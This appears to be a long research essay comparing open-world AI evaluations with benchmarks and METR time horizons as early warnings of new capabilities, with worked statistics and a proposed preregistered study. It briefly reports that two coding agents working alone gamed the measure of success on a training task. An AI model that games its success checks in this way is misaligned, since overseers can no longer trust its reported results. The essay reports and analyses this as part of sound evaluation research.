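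Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, relied on brute force. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem over and over until it gets one or two correct answers, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If it takes *K* attempts to get *r* correct answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. This can pick up rates as low as one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. On several tasks the success rate *P* grew with the number of parameters *N* according to

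P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where *c* and α are constants for the task. Plotting log(−log *P*) against log *N* therefore gives a straight line, which one can extend to larger models.

The group fitted this to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted how a 2.4-billion-parameter model would do. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a refined version of the method predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. For a second series of models, trained on different data, the prediction was 4.40% and the result was 4.28%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, the prediction of 0.31% was about a fifth higher than the actual result.

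These forecasts are impressive, but the success rates they predict are very low. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast, and none of the forecasts covers the rise from 6% to a success rate at which the model would be useful.

The method also failed on eight tasks designed to make a model pick up strange patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the straight-line prediction. The researchers fitted a curve to these results afterwards, but they hadn't predicted it. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The 20-step arithmetic can't explain the acceleration, because Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows their formula, success on the whole chain should bend the other way. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides the small differences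 it is meant to detect.

Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, offers another way to look below the floor. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a weaker overall level than models that get only a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data they get, the weaker a model can be and still succeed. The researchers described this with the formula

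E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of training examples, *E* is the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise, and the other terms are fitted constants. Setting *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt predicts when an ordinary model will start to succeed.

They fitted the formula to saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were close. They then removed the stronger saved versions to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict when a capability would emerge up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), 2.3 times for a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 times for a test of common sense. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though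 an earlier one, made with less information, had succeeded. If developers doubled their training compute every six months, these figures would mean about six months' to a year's notice.

Snell and colleagues made one prediction about a harder capability, and there is no result to check it against. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in a difficult programming benchmark, and the researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many different skills.

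Both methods work only if someone has already turned the capability into a benchmark whose answers are cheap to check. This is a more basic limitation for the kind of capability that open-world evaluations look for. At the first CRUX experiment's $25 per app, 100,000 attempts would cost $2.5 million, and Apple's reviewers would presumably object to that many submissions.

### METR's time horizon

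METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours.

They first had skilled professionals do the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, although for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve for each agent:

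P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which equals h·e^(−1.39/β) if the logarithms are natural, since σ(1.39) is about 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, and a fivefold gap would put its 80% horizon at 22 minutes. It also completed several tasks that take people more than four hours, so anyone dating capabilities by first success would have credited it with tasks of that length.

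The 50% and 80% time horizons both doubled about every seven months. They differ by a factor of four to six, or 2 to 2.6 doublings, so on that trend models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after they reach 50%. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, which shortens the delay to between nine and twelve months.

The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites March 2026 figures from METR that put these horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a factor of three apart. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, which would produce a similar gap. The arithmetic is the same as in the 20-step example, with minutes in place of steps. METR's (2026) analysis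 of modelling choices suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

The date also depends on whose working time counts. When METR tested agents on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A job that takes a maintainer an hour therefore counts as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. If the length of job that agents can do doubles every seven months, they would master this job 16 to 28 months later than one that takes a contractor an hour.

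Equal steps along the scale aren't equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For a single model, uncertainty in the estimate can outweigh every other factor. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the seven-month doubling rate, that interval covers about two years of progress. Long tasks are scarce, and METR (2026) said in its February progress report that leading models had nearly saturated even its expanded task set. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one estimate,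 because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction.

That trend is itself a form of early warning. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended it to predict that models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. No open-world evaluation produces such a forecast. But the forecast covers software tasks that a program can score, and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

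### One capability, six dates

We can compare these measures with an invented example. Suppose preparing a small company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. An agent's error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months. A bookkeeper charges $300 for the job. Each attempt by the agent costs $40, and checking the result costs another $60. For the two first-success measures, the date is the month in which success becomes more likely than not.

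| Milestone | What it requires | Month |
|---|---|---|
| First assisted success | One attempt, in which a person may fix up to three steps | 1 |
| First unaided success | At least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) | 4 |
| Cheaper than a person | Average cost per correct set of accounts below $300 | 11 |
| 50% success | Half of all attempts succeed | 15 |
| Common use | Assumed, since it depends on customers, law and habit | 30 |
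| High reliability | 99% of attempts succeed | 52 |

The order of these dates can change. The agent becomes cheaper than a bookkeeper in month 11, while it still fails most of the time, because checking its work costs little. If checking cost $200, the agent would not become cheaper until month 25, well after it reached a 50% success rate. Here the agent is in common use long before it is highly reliable, but in a trade where mistakes are dangerous, common use might have to wait for high reliability.

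Now suppose there are two tests. One is an open-world evaluation, in which the agent does the accounts of one real company. The other is a benchmark of 100 similar jobs, which the agent attempts once each, without help and with no credit for partly correct accounts. Suppose also that the open-world evaluators allow three interventions and report a success in month 1. If everyone takes a benchmark score of 50% as the sign that agents can do the job, the open-world evaluation shows the capability 14 months before the benchmark does.

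If the milestone is the first unaided success, the order reverses. At the start, the agent has only about a 1% chance of solving each job, but a 69% chance of solving at least one of the benchmark's 100 jobs. A single unaided open-world run doesn't reach a 50% chance of success until month 15. By this measure, the benchmark is at least 15 months ahead, even though the agent and the jobs are the same.

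In practice, people might well dismiss one solved job in 100 as a fluke or a faulty test. A real company's finished accounts, with a log of how the agent produced them, would be harder to dismiss, but a single run is nearly useless for establishing high reliability. If a bookkeeper waited for the benchmark to reach 50%, the agent would already have been cheaper than her for four months.

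## What evidence of early warning would have to show

In the bookkeeping example, the open-world evaluation shows the capability in month 1, the benchmark reaches 50% in month 15, and agents are in common use by month 30. If *O*, *B* and *W* stand for these dates, the open-world evaluation has two lead times:

lead over the benchmark = B − O = 14 months

lead over wide use = W − O = 29 months

The benchmark also has a lead over wide use, W − B, of 15 months. The open-world evaluation therefore leads the benchmark by 29 − 15 = 14 months.

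A test can reveal a capability long before the capability is widely used, yet no earlier than the benchmark does. If the benchmark had also shown the capability in month 1, a bookkeeper would have had the same 29 months to prepare whether she followed the benchmark or the open-world evaluation.

For the App Store experiment, only *O* is reasonably clear. *B* has no date, because no benchmark tested getting an app published. *W* is uncertain and may be close to *O*. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's reviews already seemed to be slowing down when they wrote, possibly because more developers were using coding agents, though developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the 2016 peak. Even *O* differs by audience, because the team told Apple about its result four weeks before telling the public, which gave Apple four weeks' more notice than any other app store.

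### The same ability and the same models

Success on an open-ended evaluation before a benchmark is evidence of early warning only if both measure the same ability. The App Store experiment mostly tested handling signing certificates, privacy policies and Apple's forms, while SWE-bench tests changing code. An agent could be good at one and very bad at the other, so the order in which agents succeeded at them would show very little about which kind of test reveals abilities sooner.

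Carlini's C compiler has a closer counterpart. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group developed with METR, a model has to rewrite an entire program without seeing the original code, and the new version must give exactly the same output. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced the first results on 10 April 2026, about two months after the compiler. This looks like a two-month lead for the open-world evaluation. But in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone involved in making MirrorCode wrote that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. Models could probably do some of this work before there was a benchmark to show it, so the two months may mostly reflect how long a benchmark takes to build. (Kapoor and colleagues list MirrorCode as an open-world evaluation, in which case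 there is no benchmark here to compare with.)

A benchmark built in response to an open-world run always comes after that run. Open-world evaluators do have an advantage, since Kapoor and colleagues needed only about eight hours of work and $50 to set up the App Store experiment. But that advantage ends once the benchmark exists, and the next model could well pass the benchmark first.

The two tests also have to cover the same models. If one group runs an open-world evaluation in the week a model comes out, and another group takes three months to add the model to its leaderboard, the open-world evaluation will appear to have a three-month lead that has nothing to do with the tests. Dating each signal by the release of the first model that passes removes this delay. The date when each result became available still matters to anyone who has to prepare, so a study should report both dates.

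A model's name may not be precise enough to establish early warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, received two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A table listing only "Mythos Preview" would not show which version did so.

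Developers can also run either kind of test on unreleased models and keep the results private, so the order in which results are published may differ from the order in which anyone learned of them. Outside evaluators may not get to test the strongest model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not do so for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study behind the two rejected research papers, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in AI research.

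The testing procedure may determine which kind of evaluation gives the first warning. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry group's members look for dangerous capabilities. Developers can start by comparing benchmark scores, then run slower tests, such as simulated attacks, if the scores can't show that a model is safe enough. When a developer works this way, the first warning comes from benchmarks because the developer runs the slower tests only after the scores raise concern.

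It is hard to find many models with results on the same two tests. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled public data on 62 AI systems to see whether the data could support forecasts. Only seven systems had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 with downloadable weights had a time horizon. METR's programme had produced 73% of the quantitative results. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the figures don't describe the whole field, and the analysis didn't cover open-world evaluations. Pairing open-world results with benchmark scores would probably be harder still, because evaluators run each open-world evaluation on only one or two models.

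The date when AI systems reach a threshold such as "one working day" may also depend on the version of the benchmark. Costa compared the two versions of METR's time horizon for the seven systems that had both. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

### Fixing the threshold and publishing the failures

Anyone who chooses the thresholds after seeing the results can choose which test appears to show a capability first, as the bookkeeping example shows. In a real case, people judged the C compiler by different standards. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard GCC compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Kapoor and colleagues describe enthusiasts who saw months of expert work done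 in days, and critics who compared it with what a good compiler engineer would write. An enthusiast would date the capability to February 2026, while a critic would say it hadn't arrived. The App Store experiment had a clear criterion, which was whether the app got published.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, partly because writing them up takes time and earns few citations. Kirgis and colleagues worry that AI-written research papers are so cheap to produce that a developer could submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

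Suppose 100 teams try a task once, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If one team succeeds and the others don't report their failures, readers will see one success in one attempt and are likely to think the task is much easier for agents than it is.

Repeating an open-world evaluation later doesn't fully solve this, because new material online makes later runs hard to compare with earlier ones. Later agents may even find the team's published account of the first run. If a new model succeeds where an old one failed, the reason may be that the model is better or that more useful material is online. Running the old model again on the same day as the new one would help show which, as long as its developer hasn't withdrawn it.

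Later events also have to confirm the warning, but they may not if people act on it. Apple might tighten its rules enough to prevent the flood of automated apps, and a good warning would then look like a false alarm. One solution is to split the warning into two predictions. The first is that agents will be able to publish apps cheaply and reliably by a certain date, which anyone can check by running newer models. The second is that people will use agents to publish apps on a large scale, which also depends on Apple.

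### Hits, misses and false alarms

Doctors judge a screening test by how many cases it catches and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, and the same measures apply to early warning. Suppose there are 100 tasks that people don't yet hand over to AI, and that within a year they will widely use AI for 20 of them. A warning about one of those 20 is a hit, no warning about one is a miss, and a warning about one of the other 80 is a false alarm. The table below compares two invented tests.

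| Test | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Share of warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns easily | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 | 40% |
| Warns reluctantly | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 71% |

Which test is better depends on what people do when they get a warning. If preparing costs $1 million each time, acting on the first test's warnings pays off only if preparation prevents more than $2.5 million of harm per correct warning. For the second test, the figure is $1.4 million. Many false alarms are tolerable if the response is to draft a policy, but not if it is to delay a product. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a strong result would be compelling evidence of a dangerous capability, which amounts to asking for few false alarms.

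A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold for a signal nearly always makes it earlier. Someone who predicted every January that AI was about to take over all office work would be earlier than every benchmark, but most of those predictions would be false alarms. Most of the 14-month lead in the bookkeeping example comes from holding the open-world evaluation to an easier standard. A fairer comparison would set the two thresholds so that both tests raise false alarms equally often.

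A failed open-world run can lead people to miss a capability that is about to arrive. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, the Claude agent lost a substantial amount of money through poor planning and excessive discounts. In the second phase, which used newer models, the shop began making a weekly profit. Anyone who took the first phase as a sign that agents were years away from running a small shop at a profit would soon have been proved wrong.

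Kapoor and colleagues warned that agents may soon submit apps to the App Store at scale. They didn't define "soon" or "at scale", so nobody can yet judge whether the warning was right, and there is no set date for doing so.

### What one or two runs can show

Open-world evaluators usually have only one or two runs to go on. Suppose the runs are independent and comparable, so that each has the same probability *p* of success. After one success in one run, the lower bound on *p* at 95% confidence (one-sided) is the value at which that success would have had only a 5% chance of happening. With a single run, that value is simply 5%. After *n* failures in *n* runs, the upper bound is the value that solves

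(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two failures this gives 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

| Number of runs | If all succeed, success rate is at least | If all fail, success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |

The published app could therefore have come from an agent that would nearly always succeed or from one that would fail 19 times in 20. It takes five successes in a row to show that an agent's success rate is above 50%, or five failures in a row to show that it is below 50%.

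The two rejected research papers are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%, and even that figure depends on treating two different research questions as repeats of one task. Kirgis and colleagues did five runs, including two pilots with the model's reasoning turned off and a later check with another model. Counting all five as failures would lower the upper limit to 45%, but the runs are too different to pool.

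These bounds use only whether a run succeeded or failed. Someone who reads the logs learns more, for example that the app agent needed only about 45 minutes to build and submit its app. Prior beliefs also matter. If a reader starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after one success they should expect a rate of about 67% and be 95% sure it is above 22%. The increase in the lower bound from 5% to 22% comes entirely from that starting assumption.

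With so few runs, the date when a capability appears is uncertain too. A developer might release a model every three months, with success rates on some long task of 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%. If evaluators run each model once, there is a 28% chance that they see a success by the second model, and a 23% chance that they still haven't seen one by the fourth, released six months later. A lead of a few months on one task could therefore easily be luck. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would measure the same trend much more precisely, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would usually score between 40% and 60%.

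### One expensive run or many cheap ones

If an agent has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task, a single run will miss the capability 98% of the time. By the pass@k formula, a hundred runs will include at least one success 87% of the time. A hundred $10 benchmark runs cost the same as one $1,000 open-ended run, which seems to favour the benchmark.

But the success rate itself depends on the budget. If p(b) is the chance of success in a run that costs *b*, then splitting a total budget *T* into *k* equal runs gives

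P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p(T/k))^k

Suppose a $1,000 run succeeds 60% of the time, a $100 run succeeds 10% of the time, and a $10 run never succeeds because the job can't be finished for $10. With a $1,000 budget, one $1,000 run has a 60% chance of success, ten $100 runs have a 65% chance of at least one success, and a hundred $10 runs have no chance.

According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. But a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. If a hundred models had each been stopped after spending $10 on that task, presumably none would have finished the program.

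McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of splitting a budget across several runs. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual, then calculated how often a model would succeed with one long run and with ten runs a tenth as long. The benchmarks included HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which they counted an above-median answer as a success; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields; and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

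| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget across several runs helped a lot on the two sets of questions, where a model only has to write an answer. On the other three benchmarks, where the model works step by step with tools, splitting helped only a little, and only when the total budget was very large. Newer models gained less from splitting. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, though the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The ten-run figures apply only if someone can pick out the successful run.

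If an open-world run with a $1,000 budget succeeds before a benchmark with a $10 limit shows anything, the cause may be the larger budget rather than the kind of test. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score, though going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3. Benchmarks can have large budgets too. MirrorCode's current leaderboard gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

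### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would start with perhaps 20 abilities that no AI system had yet shown, such as closing a company's annual accounts or getting a building permit from a city office. For each ability, one team would prepare an open-world task and another would build a benchmark of similar jobs, and both teams would finish before any model could do the task or the benchmark jobs. Some abilities should be hard enough that models probably won't gain them during the study, because otherwise there would be no way to count false alarms.

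The researchers would then preregister the study by publishing the tasks, budgets, thresholds and permitted interventions before collecting any results. They would also need a rule for which future models to test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes such a rule for a different problem. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can keep changing the prompt until the result looks significant. Under the proposed rule, researchers commit to their whole procedure in advance and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompt for that model. The preregistration names the eligible model families, sets limits on things like price, and settles what to do if a new family appears. In the paper's own test, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous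 model did not produce one on the next.

Each new model would attempt every open-world task five times. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five runs solve it, a rule that would work well here too. An agent with a 2% success rate would pass by luck about 0.4% of the time, and one with a 50% success rate would pass 81% of the time. An agent would have an even chance of passing at a success rate of about 31%, so a benchmark score of 31% would be a comparable threshold. The open-world tasks and the benchmark would use the same scaffold and budget per attempt.

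Researchers would retest an older model on the open-world tasks each time they tested a new model, to show how much the internet had changed. If a benchmark needed replacing, they would have to test many models on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion between versions of the kind he examined would take 23 to 31 systems. The researchers would publish every run, including abandoned ones, and a separate group would record when each ability came into wide use.

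The main result would be the number of pairs in which the open-world task's signal appeared on an earlier model than the benchmark's. If all 20 pairs had a clear order, one kind of test would have to come first in at least 15 to suggest a real difference, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. In many pairs, both signals would probably appear on the same model, and the study would then need more pairs.

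At $1,000 a run, 20 tasks done five times each would cost $100,000 per model, or $200,000 with the older model included. Six new models a year would bring this to $1.2 million. A large funder could afford that, since Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million in its 2025 call. Finding people to read the logs of 1,200 long runs a year would be harder. The team might have to limit close reading to the successes and a random sample of the failures.

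No published study appears to have done this, although parts of it exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers publicly registered their design before building the test. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models under the same conditions, but only on benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions before showing them any results. Their method can be repeated with new unpublished papers, whose answers aren't yet online. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and those tests would supply the open-world half of one pair.

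## The argument that real-world evaluation comes first

The CRUX team plans to keep running these experiments because it expects them to show new capabilities early. Kapoor and colleagues give their reasons in different parts of the paper and never set them out as a formal argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. A saturated benchmark can't register new gains.
2. Benchmarks understate what AI systems can do at their best. A benchmark needs many tasks, and they have to be cheap, precise and easy for a program to grade.
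3. Open-world evaluations allow large budgets and human help, so they show what a system can do under favourable conditions.
4. What a system can do under favourable conditions soon becomes common.

Therefore, open-world evaluations give earlier warning than benchmarks.

Only the last premise is about wide use, so someone could accept the other three and still doubt that these capabilities will matter to anyone soon.

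### Saturation and harder benchmarks

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks) that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations." Kapoor and colleagues point out that this left Anthropic relying on noisier methods.

A benchmark becomes less useful well before scores reach 100%. Suppose a new model fails half as often as an old one on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If the old model scored 50%, the new one should score about 75%, a gap nearly four times the comparison's random error of about 6.6 points. If the old model scored 96%, the new one should score about 98%, and the 2-point gap is smaller than the random error of 2.4 points. Users would meet half as many failures in both cases, but the scores would show it only in the first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes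 this with a general model in which a benchmark's tasks have a fixed spread of difficulty. As AI systems improve, the easy tasks no longer distinguish between them, so the score becomes less informative even though it is calculated correctly.

People keep making harder benchmarks, though. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at release. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero. Developers can also keep replacing the tasks. Snorkel AI releases new public tasks for one of its benchmarks about every six months and bases the official leaderboard on tasks it keeps private.

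Kapoor and colleagues reply that a new version can take months, and that older models must then be rerun before they can be compared with new ones. Many faults surface only when a more capable model finds a shortcut the designers hadn't thought of, so Kapoor and colleagues expect this to happen more often as agents improve. Scores on very hard benchmarks also start near zero. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 0.1% is half a task, and under Press's rule a threefold improvement wouldn't show. Such a benchmark may last for years, but it provides no warning during the first part of that time.

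The premise is true of any single benchmark but not of benchmarks taken together. The key question is whether one benchmark saturates before models start to make progress on the next. That did not happen in coding in early 2026. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it could recommend SWE-Bench Pro, on which models already scored well above zero. For getting an app published, there was no benchmark to saturate.

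### Small budgets and simulated worlds

Evaluators running a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each one. At the App Store experiment's price, 500 tasks would cost $500,000 per model. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need that many tasks only if they want to know how well a system does on average. To find out the best it can do, they can spend the whole budget on one task.

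But benchmark designers can spend more. MirrorCode, for example, allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. They can also use better scaffolds. Yutori's *MacAgentBench Leaderboard*, which covers tasks on a Mac desktop, lists the same models in several scaffolds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 34.2% in a basic scaffold. In OpenClaw, a popular scaffold that can use a browser and keep working for days, it scores 63.3% at a little over half the cost. GPT-5.4 gains far less, from 58.4% to 60.7%, so Gemini is 24 points behind it in the basic scaffold but slightly ahead in OpenClaw. To find the best that AI can do on these tasks, evaluators can run each model in every scaffold and take the highest score.

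A bigger budget doesn't help when the task is hard to simulate. A benchmark of app publishing would need a substitute for Apple, including its forms, security certificates and reviewers, who take days to answer and may raise objections. Kapoor and colleagues, whose agent dealt with Apple itself, argue that as agents get better, an artificial environment that still challenges them takes so much work to build that using the real one can be cheaper as well as more realistic. A person also can't solve CAPTCHAs for several hundred tasks every time a new model comes out.

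The claim that benchmarks understate ability is therefore most convincing for jobs that involve other people and institutions. In programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result, benchmarks understate ability mainly because evaluators have kept budgets low.

### Who did the work

If people can help an agent, it may be hard to say who deserves credit for a success. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the measure of success. Claude Code succeeded when a researcher guided it, so the credit belongs to both. The network it trained could carry out multi-step computations that had not been in the training data. Kapoor and colleagues include this experiment in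 their survey of open-world evaluations.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that headline results can overstate how much an agent did by itself, and they recommend that evaluators record when, why and how people stepped in. This works well when someone restarts a crashed program. But if the helper contributes ideas, even a complete record won't show whether the agent would have had the same ideas later without help.

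Human help matters less if the purpose of an evaluation is to warn people. Suppose a job that used to take an expert a week now takes ten minutes of her time because an agent does the rest. She can do many more of these jobs, so anyone who depends on the job being slow and expensive has reason to prepare, whether the expert or the agent deserves the credit. Evaluators do need to make clear that the warning is about experts working with agents, because a warning about agents working alone would call for different preparations.

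### From possible to common

Kapoor and colleagues hedge the last premise, saying only that such capabilities may become common soon. They also hold that the use of AI spreads more slowly than its capabilities grow, which gives institutions time to adapt. These views are in some tension, because slower adoption means more notice from an early success but less reason to expect the capability to be common soon.

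A best-case success may also stay unreliable for years. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Security is another obstacle. The CRUX team used OpenClaw despite its known security weaknesses because the team wanted to find the limit of what agents could do, but Kapoor and colleagues note that such risks may hold back adoption even while models improve. For example, a company with customer data to protect might wait a long time for a safer scaffold.

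How much unreliability matters depends largely on whom the failures harm. Suppose a spammer has an agent submit 1,000 apps at $25 each, and Apple approves only one in ten. The spammer gets 100 published apps for $250 each, and Apple's reviewers must handle the other 900. An accountant whose agent got nine out of ten sets of accounts wrong would soon lose their clients. The premise is fairly plausible for spam, fraud and anything else where people can try many times and ignore the failures, provided nobody catches and bans them first. It is much less plausible for professional work, where a client can infer very little about the next job from one success.

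### What open-world evaluation gives up

The first weakness Kapoor and colleagues discuss in their own method is that other researchers can't easily repeat an open-world evaluation. They cite the statistician David Donoho, who calls shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning, because researchers could develop methods independently and then test them on the same tasks. Open-world evaluations lose most of this advantage. Two groups that give an agent nominally the same task may get results that aren't comparable, and a handful of runs can't show which of two models is better.

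Arvind Narayanan, one of the leaders of CRUX, says in Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that many teams began open-world evaluations at about the same time. He sees this as a sign of "pent-up demand" for new kinds of evaluation. Because they started at about the same time, the teams worked without common standards. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of the ability under test, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of what the result cost.

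Independent checks are rare as well. Four of the ten evaluations in the survey came at least partly from the company that made the model. In one, an OpenAI employee had GPT-5.3 Codex work on a design tool for 25 hours, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. He described how the agent planned and checked its work but said little about how good the finished tool was. Developers are well placed to run these evaluations because they know their models well and have the resources for long runs, but they also have an interest in striking results.

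Open-ended evaluations also require money and experts. Their cost ranged from under $100 to perhaps $50,000 each. A program can check whether code passes a test, but judging a compiler takes someone who knows compilers. Reading the logs takes even more time. According to AI as Normal Technology, the CRUX team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs from its second experiment, in which agents tried to do open-ended AI research.

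The longest logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. Reading 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore use software to search the logs, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that any such search can miss important behaviour, which is a problem for a method that relies on close reading. They recommend publishing the logs so that other people can look for what the evaluators missed, and having a second agent watch the first one while it works.

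They accept the loss of standardisation because they think standardisation is partly what makes benchmarks unrealistic. That trade is reasonable for finding out whether AI can do a task at all, but less so for finding out when it became able to, because that requires comparing models over time.

### The argument that benchmarks come first

One can argue for the opposite order from equally plausible premises:

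1. To turn a task into a benchmark, someone has to specify it precisely and write a program to grade it.
2. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade.
3. They train on such tasks first, because models learn fastest from them.
4. Skills carry over from these tasks to messy real-world jobs only later, and only in part.

Therefore, success on benchmarks comes before success in the real world.

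The first two premises come from Kapoor and colleagues. They write that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A benchmark already includes the tasks and scoring program that this training needs. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training models.

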